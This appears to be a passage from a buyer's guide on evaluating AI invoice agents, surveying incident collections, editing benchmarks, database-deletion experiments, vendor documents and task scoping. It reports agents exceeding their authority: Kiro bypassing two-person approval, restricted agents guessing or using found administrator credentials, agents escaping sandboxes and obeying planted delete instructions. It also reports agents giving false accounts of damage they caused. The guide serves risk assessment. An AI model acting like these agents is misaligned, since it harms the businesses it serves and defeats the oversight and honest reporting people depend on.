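A misdirected action is the right action applied to the wrong thing, such as changing the live database instead of the test copy, or entering the correct sum in the wrong unit. Wang, Alam and colleagues studied one such incident, a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet. The wholesaler's agent might enter one supplier's new bank account in the record of another supplier with a similar name.

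An agent can also take down a business system without losing any data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, cite an incident in which Amazon's Kiro coding agent was assigned to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's high-level access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

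### What the incident collections show

Three recent collections show which of these harms people report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the third and broadest.

| | Wang, Alam and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Harm or successful attacks through an agent's actions | Misuse of files by coding agents | Agent-related events, including flaws and demonstrations |
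| Period | January 2025 to October 2026 | February 2024 to March 2026 | 2022 to September 2026 |
| How the researchers collected it | AI models searched the web and checked reports against primary sources | Mostly from public bug reports, with AI help in labelling | From 17 kinds of source, with a second person reviewing every record |
| Size | 199 incidents | 290 reports, of which 207 describe incidents or working exploits | 487 records |

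Wang, Alam and colleagues started with 253 reports. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail such as a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. After they excluded more reports, such as those in which the agent hadn't chosen the harmful action, 199 remained.

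Of those 199 incidents, 72 harmed people or companies outside a test. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by 10 cases of disclosure and 10 in which an agent got out of the environment meant to hold it. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a high-impact action where a human process would have required confirmation or a limit (21).

No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 incidents, and only two were prompt injection. But 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products involved an attacker. So a customer who asks a vendor only about prompt injection is asking about a small part of the recorded harm. The incident count may understate attacks, because thieves have reason to keep successful ones quiet, while an agent that wipes a database is hard to miss.

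The same researchers tested whether the causes named in reports were the real ones. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, nearly all in matched versions with and without the supposed hazard. In the Replit case, for example, the agent's tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the mistake in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilt cases it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same cases. So newer models may avoid more of these mistakes, but removing the hazard worked better than changing the model.

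Of the 207 incidents and exploits that Zhong and colleagues studied, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the report made clear whether the victim could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These cases come mainly from programmers' own computers, where nobody may have backed up the latest work, so an accounting system with proper backups should fare better.

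Users couldn't rely on the agent to warn them. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, but 10% found out later, and 8% hadn't noticed by the time a security researcher reported the case. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that can undo an agent's changes.

Such percentages depend heavily on what a collection includes. In 336 of the registry's records, a system built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. But across the full registry, only five of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations describe actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. If Kumar and colleagues had collected fewer demonstrations, the share with harm would have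 risen even though the agents were no more dangerous. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share from 24% to 40%.

### Why the collections give no failure rate

The wholesaler can't use these collections to estimate how often an agent will fail per invoice, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. The 72 incidents in the wild would mean a failure rate of about one in 1,400 if they came from 100,000 tasks, or about one in 140 million if they came from ten billion. Both task counts are guesses, and the collections can't rule out either.

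The count of failures is also incomplete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gathered 695 incidents from two public repositories, then checked a sample of 280 entries that their search had passed over. Of these, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed more than 200. Companies also keep many incidents private. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, but the rise could reflect worse agents, more agents or more interest in reporting incidents.

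The percentages from the rebuilt incidents are real rates, but only for sessions that deliberately included the hazard. A customer can conclude from them that letting an agent's tests use the live database is dangerous, but can infer little about the risk in everyday work.

Individual records can also mislead. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes an AI-generated summary of the DataTalks.Club case. The summary, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, omits the fact that AWS restored the data the next day.

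For an invoice agent, the most serious bias in incident reports is that they miss silent corruption. People report a missing database, but they can't report a wrong price that nobody has noticed. Evidence of such errors has to come from experiments in which the researchers know what the data should look like.

### DELEGATE-52: an experiment on silent corruption

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft, 2026) measures how well models preserve a document over a long series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

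Checking hundreds of edited documents would normally require experts to write out the correct answers. The researchers avoided this by using edits that can be reversed. One of their documents is the expense ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The test runs as follows:

1. The model gets the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a fresh session, the model gets those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. If it has made no mistakes, the result matches the original.
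3. A program compares the two ledgers and gives a score from 0 to 100.
4. The next pair of edits starts from the merged ledger, including any errors. After ten pairs, the model has made 20 edits.

Each field has its own scoring program, which compares meaning instead of spelling. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Most documents were a few pages long, and the model also received related files that it didn't need, as it might in an office.

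The researchers ran 19 models. These are average scores for the three best, all from early 2026, and for one of them with tools:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

The three best models therefore lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Weaker models mostly left content out, whereas the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to spot.

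In individual runs, a model would often return a document nearly intact several times and then ruin a large part of it at once, although the averages suggest slow, steady decay. Drops of at least ten points in a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% of the total damage. By the 20th edit, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such drop. Perfect results in the first few edits are therefore limited evidence that later ones will be good. Two older models, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, had almost the same score after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

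Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it without loss. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it scores at least 98 points after 20 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 fields. They suggest that models do best where a program can check the answer, because developers can use such checks in training. A vendor's success with coding agents is therefore weak evidence that its invoice agent will work well.

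Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and at 59.9 on those of about 10,000. In the main test, removing the irrelevant files raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8.

All four models tested with a basic harness, which let them read files, write files and run code, did worse than they did without it, by about six points on average. The tools let them change one line without retyping the rest, but they still often wrote out whole files, and the exchanges with the tools gave them more text to handle. GPT-5.4 ran code more often than the older models, and its performance fell less than most.

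Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which nobody checks the work between steps. The scores don't measure whether a model completed its tasks or whether a user would be satisfied, and the basic harness doesn't represent commercial products, which can add checks and specialised tools. Microsoft gives a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. The range for strong models fits the five best scores in the paper.

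Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in this reading, but the main points are fair. Few people split and merge the same ledger ten times. The invoice agent mostly changes one field at a time in the accounting system, and a bad change there can't garble the rest of the ledger. The test resembles the wholesaler's use much more closely if the wholesaler exports its supplier list to a spreadsheet and asks the agent to reorganise it. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest edits in the test.

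### Newer models

Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o, from 2024, ended at 14.7, while GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, ended at 71.5. Laban and colleagues tested no newer models, so the evidence on later ones comes from other tests of a model's ability to make the requested change and leave everything else alone.

Wu and Wu tested three office agents on 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and finalized the results in September 2026. One was OpenAI's Codex, which the records list with the model gpt-6-sol. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly, but failed eight because a hidden worksheet had become visible. A wholesaler could easily email such a workbook to a supplier and reveal its profit margins on the previously hidden sheet.

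Codex passed 44 of the 70 medium tasks. In five of its 26 failures, it made all the requested changes but also damaged something else. None of the three agents passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes across three files, although nearly all the files they returned were valid. Codex averaged 51 out of 100 on the hard tasks.

The zero on the hard tasks needs careful interpretation, because an agent failed a task if it missed any one requirement, and no agent made all the requested changes in any of them. Wu and Wu also acknowledge that their automatic checks may reject acceptable alternatives, and no independent human reviewers had confirmed the verdicts. The results of the easier tasks are more informative because the cause of each failure is clearer.

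Deleting code is also harder than the Python result suggests. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested twelve models on 200 tasks that only required removing code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 79%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 74%. When most models failed, they left some of the code behind. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it usually removed the right code but also deleted or changed code it should have kept. *DocOps* (2026), another test of document editing, found that agents did markedly worse when they had to keep track of more steps and preserve more of a document's structure.

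So newer models still change things they shouldn't. These tests can't show how much GPT-6 would lose in DELEGATE-52, but given the trend, it would probably be less than 25%.

### What decides the damage in a database

An invoice agent works mainly on a database, whose engine (the software that stores the data) may be able to undo a mistake. Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, published two experiments in November 2026 on whether the model, the agent's permissions or the database engine matters most.

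In the first experiment, a script rather than an AI agent made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row, in four common database engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without a backup, almost every mistake had the same lasting effect in all four. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, the researchers recovered every protected record. They had made the backup just beforehand, so the result shows that the vendors' procedures work, but not how much data a busy company would recover.

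In the second experiment, agents worked for an invented online shop with live data and a test copy. Six small, freely available models ran 9,468 trials on nine engines. Each task sounded ordinary but contained a hazard. One asked the agent to clear junk from the test copy, another to free disk space, and another to count cancelled orders during a freeze on changes. The researchers marked every fiftieth live record as protected and compared the data before and after each trial. They counted a loss as permanent only if the engine's undo features couldn't reverse it.

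The main results cover four of the models, with 432 trials for each engine and type of account. This table gives the number of trials with permanent loss on five of the engines:

| Engine | Any protected records, default account | Original records, default account | Original records, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 29 |
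| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 0 |

In the trials that account for the difference between the first two columns, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table, kept beside the live data. In many of these trials, the agent had followed its instructions exactly. For example, in one task it was told to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup.

Agents on Cassandra were no more careful than the others, and they destroyed protected records in 62 trials. The researchers recovered everything because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table. Restricted accounts helped when they blocked the command that caused the loss. On Valkey, this was usually a command that wipes a whole database. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account couldn't delete or empty a table in one command, but it could still delete rows, and some agents did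 that after their first attempt failed.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default accounts, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, and from 0% to 15.5% depending on the engine. On the hazardous tasks, the results were inconclusive about whether attempted damage varied more between engines or between models. The researchers' first count had shown four times as much variation between engines as between models, but it included deletions the tasks had asked for.

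Some of the figures depend on how the researchers set up the test. They had cleared the log that MySQL keeps by default, which might have helped to restore data on a real server. On Valkey, they had put the live data in the database that every connection opens by default, so a wipe meant for the test copy could erase the live data by accident.

Restricted agents also looked for other ways to get access. In one task, they guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, without success. Elsewhere, agents came across a working administrator password in 106 trials, where the researchers had left it in a table. They used it in 24 of those trials, mostly to make a requested change that their own account couldn't make. PocketOS lost its database after an agent found a token in much the same way.

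Kaya and colleagues used small models, mainly as a source of realistic mistakes, and didn't test frontier models or commercial agents. Their findings about the engines should carry over to other models, because deleting a table has the same effect whichever model does it, but the frequency of mistakes may not. Size made no clear difference among the models they compared, but the largest had only 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used about 3 billion of them at a time.

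The incidents rebuilt by Wang, Alam and colleagues allow a rough comparison with stronger models. Those models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions that had a hazard but no attacker, so ordinary misjudgements aren't limited to small models. On the four engines that use standard SQL commands, the small models obeyed a planted note telling them to delete orders in 35% to 48% of the trials in which they read it. But in the rebuilt incidents with hidden or untrusted instructions, harm ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A customer with a strong model should therefore expect fewer losses from hidden instructions than the database experiment found.

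The wholesaler probably can't choose the engine behind its accounting system, but it can ask the provider which of the agent's changes could be undone, and for how long.

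## What vendor documents and public benchmarks reveal about an agent's limits

Before running its own tests, the wholesaler can read what others have published about the agent. The vendor will offer much of this material unprompted. Little of it will concern this agent handling the wholesaler's invoices, so the wholesaler needs to check what each test covered and who ran it.

| Document | What it measures | Who produces it | Product or model? |
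|---|---|---|---|
| System card | A model's abilities and unsafe behaviour in selected tests | The model provider | Usually the model, sometimes the provider's own agent |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over its service and its customers' data | An accounting firm the vendor pays | The service the report describes, but not the agent's decisions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification body the organisation pays | Neither: it covers the organisation |
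| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls written for agents, plus tests of the agent | Outside auditors and testers | The product, in the version and set-up tested |
| Case study | Results at one customer | The vendor | The product, at somebody else's company |
| Public benchmark | Scores on a fixed set of tasks | Researchers, data companies or model providers | Usually the model, in a harness the testers chose |

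### System cards

A system card is a document describing how a new model behaved in its provider's tests. A vendor may forward one when a customer asks about safety. The results apply only partly to the rented agent, because its harness may differ from the one used in the tests.

The launch page for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describes a way for the model to keep notes when a session grows too long, so that it loses less in repeated summaries. This might have stopped the OpenClaw assistant from deleting its user's emails. But OpenAI introduced the feature in Codex, where users at first had to switch it on, and another vendor's invoice agent could run on Astra without it.

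Another result on the launch page is closer to the wholesaler's concerns. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. That is a big improvement, though OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models. A buyer should ask whether Astra had safeguards that the older model lacked, whether the rented product has them, and how many cases were tested. Zero failures in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

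The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 products instead of models. It has eight safety fields for each product, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of those 240 fields. Only four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself. The gaps were concentrated in safety, since only 227 of all 1,350 fields in the catalogue were empty.

A field may be empty even if someone ran a test, because the researchers read public documents and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. They also left out agents built for a single domain, which would exclude most invoice agents. Smaller vendors of such agents probably publish less, if anything.

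Vendors have disclosed more since the Index's cutoff of 31 December 2025. Besides the Astra result, OpenAI has published its security guide for companies, and Microsoft lists jobs that Payables Agent can't do. These documents are useful, but a list of unsupported features isn't a safety evaluation. Without a new count, it's hard to know how many of the 135 gaps remain.

### Certificates

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security. The company can add other categories, including "processing integrity", which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor doesn't test how often the agent makes mistakes on a task such as reading invoices for either type, so a vendor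 that reviews every software change properly might still sell an agent that misreads numbers.

The wholesaler should check that the system described in the report includes the agent, since the vendor may have commissioned the report for an older product. It should also read the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed. Vendors can exclude subcontractors, possibly including the model provider, from the examination. The auditor's conclusion may also assume that customers operate certain controls themselves, such as closing old accounts. If the wholesaler doesn't operate those controls, the conclusion doesn't hold for it.

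ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and reviews its systems. A company can be certified under the standard and still sell a mediocre agent. The certificate states which activities it covers.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the wholesaler wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 for agents, and certification includes technical tests as well as a review of controls. The company also works on insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to care about losses, but it benefits from issuing certificates. The wholesaler should ask for the test results and check whether the tested agent had the same tools and permissions the wholesaler plans to grant.

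### Case studies and demonstrations

A case study at least concerns the product, but the vendor chooses which customer and which number to show. Suppose it features a distributor whose agent handles 80% of invoices without help. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) explains why that needn't mean 80% less work. If the remaining 20% of invoices take twice as long as the average, they account for 40% of the original labour.

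At the wholesaler, 20% of the 190 daily invoices is 38. If a clerk spends five minutes on an average invoice, a day's invoices take nearly 16 hours. At ten minutes each, the 38 difficult ones take more than six hours. Checking the other 152 for a minute each adds two and a half hours, which reduces the time saved to 44%. Invoices handled "without help" can also be wrong, because the agent may confidently enter the wrong amount instead of asking for help. Correcting its mistakes would reduce the saving further.

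*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes calculating the value of using an agent as the labour saved, errors avoided and extra revenue, minus the expected loss from wrong changes and the costs of computing, tools and oversight. A case study that reports only hours saved leaves out every term except labour.

Live demonstrations can mislead too. Ali and colleagues describe how a global bank's innovation laboratory arranged demonstrations of ten agent platforms on three kinds of work, including process automation. A panel scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as memory, planning and support for open standards.

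The scores tracked each other suspiciously well. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and normally has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. Eight of the nine qualities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, even though a platform that stores information well won't necessarily connect well to other companies' software. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a polished presentation raised every score. Ease of use was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66, perhaps because panel members could judge it for themselves.

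The bank had helped vendors prepare, used the vendors' own figures for speed and cost, and didn't test any attacks. In the credit-risk exercise, the panel assessed how well a platform adapted to the subject, not whether its answers were correct. A wholesaler that watches a vendor process five clean invoices is in a similar position. It should at least bring its own invoices, including a bad one.

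### Reading a benchmark: the Remote Labor Index

A public benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so the vendor can't pick the example. The Remote Labor Index comes from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, such as 3D models, floor plans, advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

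The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces a finished piece of work. Three human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

The best rate in October 2025 was 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* revised this to 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The revision may only reflect a different count, since 37 of the 230 projects that Scale keeps private is 16.1% and 38 of all 240 is 15.8%. The 15.8% score was still the highest on the leaderboard in late July. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best available agent would probably do better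 now.

The sixfold rise reflects changed test conditions as well as better models. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. Scale Labs gives those agents' budget as $30. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. A vendor that charges a dollar per invoice can't afford to give its agent these resources for each one.

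The choice of judge also affects the score. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models roughly correctly but greatly overstated how good the newest ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude, which a judge can catch only by opening the 3D file. When a vendor quotes an accuracy figure, the customer can ask whether a person or another model marked the answers.

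Even a perfectly measured automation rate wouldn't show how often an agent matches the wholesaler's invoices correctly. The 2.5% and the 16.1% are averages over very different work, done by other agents. The most common fault in the early failures was amateurish quality, whereas an invoice match is either right or wrong. An agent's results on 3D or animation projects may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will match invoices correctly or prepare the same payment twice.

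The projects are also tidier than office work. Brand and Burnham note that the agent gets all the information it needs and little else, whereas a clerk spends much of the day on invoices with no order number. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the benchmark didn't fall as projects took people longer, so a task that is quick for a person, such as matching an invoice, isn't necessarily easy for an agent.

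The research group Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its catalogue of benchmarks. It also uses the labels "Verified" and "Flawed", and a buyer can look up a benchmark in the catalogue before giving much weight to a vendor's chart.

### Benchmarks closer to the job

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include long accounting tasks that involve accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.8%, plus or minus 4.0 points, and Fable 5.1 had 61.0%, so the two were effectively tied. These scores are better evidence about an invoice agent than the Remote Labor Index, but they don't predict how well the wholesaler's agent will perform. Most of the wholesaler's invoices are probably much simpler than a long accounting assignment, and the agent it rents from a vendor may use a cheaper model.

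Public test scores may also overstate some models' abilities more than others'. Mercor wrote additional questions for BrowseComp, a public test of finding information online. GPT-6 Sol outscored Sonnet 5.5 on the original, 89.4% to 86.6%, but scored lower on Mercor's version, 63.2% to 73.0%. Mercor's questions may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions.

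Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks given to six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That is the share of the marking scheme they met, not the share of tasks they finished, so someone would still have to complete the partly finished work. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither these newer models nor four others met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

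A high score also doesn't show whether the agent stays within its authority. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 103 agent benchmarks and flagged only 8 as covering authorisation and 11 as covering consequential actions.

### Grading the evidence behind a claim

AgentStripes is a method for assessing one released version of an agent. Naik and colleagues check 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent protects secrets and whether something stops a run that would otherwise continue forever. They rate each capability from 0 to 3 and separately grade the evidence, which ranges from documentation to independent testing.

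Each 12.5 points of a weighted score is worth one stripe, up to seven stripes. Documents and code alone can justify at most two. For a third stripe or higher, someone must have demonstrated the safety behaviours in actual runs.

Suppose the invoice vendor's brochure promises that the agent never changes bank details without approval. A log from a run in which a person refused approval and the bank details stayed the same would give the wholesaler more reason to believe this than documentation alone. An outside tester's report of repeated failed attempts to get around the approval would be stronger evidence still.

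Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public code repositories, using only code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no definite level because the AI models acting as judges hadn't seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. The researchers had also revised the rules after seeing their first results, and they haven't yet validated the levels. A buyer can therefore use the idea of two separate marks without relying much on the number of stripes.

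### Minimum requirements

A scoring sheet with weighted averages has a flaw: a vendor can make up for a dangerous weakness by being good at everything else. Ali and colleagues propose pass-or-fail gates that come before any scoring. Their gates cover authorisation, complete records of the agent's actions, resistance to prompt injection, where the data is stored, human approval and minimum reliability. Only a platform that passes all of them gets a score:

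score = the sum, over all capabilities, of weight × (panel rating − 1) ÷ 9

The weights add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from a rating between 1 and 10 and dividing the result by 9 gives a number from 0 to 1. The buyer chooses the platform with the highest score among those that pass and meet its limits on cost and speed.

Suppose vendor A's agent scores 0.80 on capability and vendor B's scores 0.60, but A's works only from an administrator's account, so it scores 0 on authorisation while B's scores 1. If authorisation counts for 10% of a weighted average, A gets 0.72 (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0) and B gets 0.64 (0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1). The wholesaler would then hire A's agent, even though it can delete supplier records. If authorisation is a pass/fail requirement instead, the wholesaler rejects A before comparing scores.

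The bank's exercise measured only capability, so Ali and colleagues haven't shown how the gates work in practice. Some gates will be hard to set. Account permissions are easy to treat as pass or fail, but resistance to prompt injection is a matter of degree, and a buyer that demands perfect resistance may rule out every vendor. The wholesaler could instead list the attacks the agent must withstand and rely on account permissions to limit the damage from others.

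### Ten questions for the vendor

"We haven't measured that" is a better reply than any of the weak answers below, because the wholesaler then knows what to cover in its own trials. The wholesaler may also want to note which answers the vendor would put in the contract.

| Question | What a weak answer sounds like |
|---|---|
| 1. Which model, harness version and settings produced your accuracy figure, and will we get the same ones? | "We always use the best models available." |
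| 2. What counted as a success, who marked the answers, and which cases did you leave out? | "It's 98% accurate." |
| 3. At the customer in your case study, how many invoices did people still handle, check or correct, and how long did that take? | "They automated 80% of their invoices." |
| 4. Who has tested the safety of this agent, as opposed to its model, and can we read the results? | The vendor sends the model provider's system card. |
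| 5. Does your SOC 2 report cover this agent, which period does it cover, and which subcontractors does it exclude? | "We're fully SOC 2 compliant." |
| 6. Can the agent do the job from an account that can't delete suppliers or change bank details? | "It works best with full access." |
| 7. Can you show us a log of a run in which another system refused the agent's request, including what it did next? | The vendor repeats the demonstration with a clean invoice. |
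| 8. What happened when testers hid instructions in invoices, and who designed those attacks? | "The model is trained to ignore that sort of thing." |
| 9. Which kinds of invoice does the agent get wrong most often? | "We haven't come across any it can't handle." |
| 10. When you change the model, the harness or a tool, which tests do you repeat, and do you tell us first? | "You get improvements automatically." |

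## Writing down what the agent may do

After learning from the vendor's answers what the agent can do, the wholesaler must decide what it may do and write that down in a task scope, which lists the actions, data and amounts allowed for a given job. Testers need the scope to know what counts as a failure, and the administrator needs it to decide which permissions to grant.

### What the agent can do and what it should do

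The invoice agent in OpenAI's example can renew the document-signing subscription, but it shouldn't, because nobody gave it the job of committing the firm to a contract.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating company agents, separates capability (whether the agent can perform a task) from control (whether it can do so within its authority), so an agent can do a task perfectly and still fail on control. In one example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the payment must not go out without the approval required for that amount.

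The wholesaler can deal with the renewal in advance with a rule that the agent may prepare a payment only for an invoice that matches a purchase order. If nobody has ordered another year of the subscription, the bill goes to a clerk, even if the agent doesn't recognise it as a new contract.

### Drawing up the scope

1. List every action the job needs. The wholesaler could take 100 of last month's invoices, including some awkward ones, and note everything the clerks did with them. A list written from memory will probably miss rare actions, such as applying a credit note.
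2. For each action, record which data the agent reads or changes.
3. Record whether someone can undo the action, and how. A clerk can reverse a ledger entry, but nobody can unsend an email.
4. Set the largest amount or number of records, both for a single action and for a day.
5. Name the person who decides in doubtful cases, and define "doubtful" by facts that someone can check, such as a missing order number.
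6. Write down what the agent must never do, even if a clerk or an invoice asks for it.

The wholesaler's scope might look like this:

| Action | Data | Can someone undo it? | Limit | Who decides in doubtful cases | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice emails | Invoice mailbox | No, once the contents reach an outsider | This mailbox only | IT manager | Open staff mailboxes |
| Match an invoice to its order | Purchase orders, read only | Nothing to undo | One invoice at a time | Purchasing clerk, if the totals differ | Change an order |
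| Enter an invoice | Ledger | Yes, with a reversing entry | $5,000 each, 250 a day | Accounts clerk, if the order number is missing or the invoice looks like a duplicate | Post to a closed month |
| Update a supplier's address | Supplier records | Yes, from the accounting log | 10 records a day | Accounts clerk, if the request comes from an unfamiliar sender | Create a supplier, or change a phone number or bank account |
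| Prepare a payment | Payment forms | Yes, until the finance manager releases it | $5,000 each, $300,000 a day in total | Finance manager | Pay without a matching order, or enter an account number |
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Invoice mailbox | Yes, until a clerk sends it | One supplier's data per reply | Accounts clerk | Send the reply |

Payments need a daily dollar limit because the limits on their size and number still allow a large total. At $5,000 each, 250 payments come to $1.25 million, more than five times the $228,000 paid on a normal day.

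The ban on changing phone numbers protects a check in the finance manual, which tells clerks to phone a supplier before changing its bank account. A fraudster who first gets the agent to change the phone number will answer that call. Each change might look harmless by itself, so OpenAI advises reviewing an agent's abilities in combination as well as one by one.

Sure would also record who owns the agent, who may give it work and which other systems it depends on. These details apply to the whole job and can go above the table.

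### How much damage the scope allows

Besides the maximum completed effect (the worst an agent can do before someone or something else must decide), OpenAI's guide uses two other terms for how much harm is possible:

- The reachable surface is everything open to the agent: which systems and records it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send data or money.
- The blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the enforced safeguards have worked.

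Suppose the wholesaler has 400 active suppliers, so the average supplier sends ten invoices and receives $12,000 a month. At first, the agent may enter bank account details in supplier records and on payment forms. The wholesaler then removes that permission and leaves the rest of the agent's scope unchanged.

| | Agent can enter bank accounts | Agent can only read them |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Invoice mailbox, orders, ledger, payment forms and supplier records, including bank accounts | The same data, but the agent can't change a bank account |
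| Maximum completed effect | Wrong bank accounts in all 400 supplier records | 250 wrong ledger entries in a day, which a clerk can reverse |
| Blast radius | Up to $300,000 a day paid into strangers' accounts until someone notices | Up to $300,000 a day in duplicate payments and overcharges, all paid to existing suppliers |

The dollar limit is the same in both columns. Removing the permission changes who receives the money, which affects how likely the wholesaler is to get it back. An existing supplier can refund an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill, but a thief won't return the money.

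In the first column, the finance manager must still release each payment, so the most the agent can do on its own is change the supplier records. But if she checks only the name and the amount, her approval doesn't cover where the money goes.

The wholesaler has to remove the permission in both places. If it locked only the supplier records, the agent could still type a wrong account straight into a payment form.

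### The scope in symbols

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a formal version of a task scope, which they call an operational envelope. It has five components:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

| Component | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
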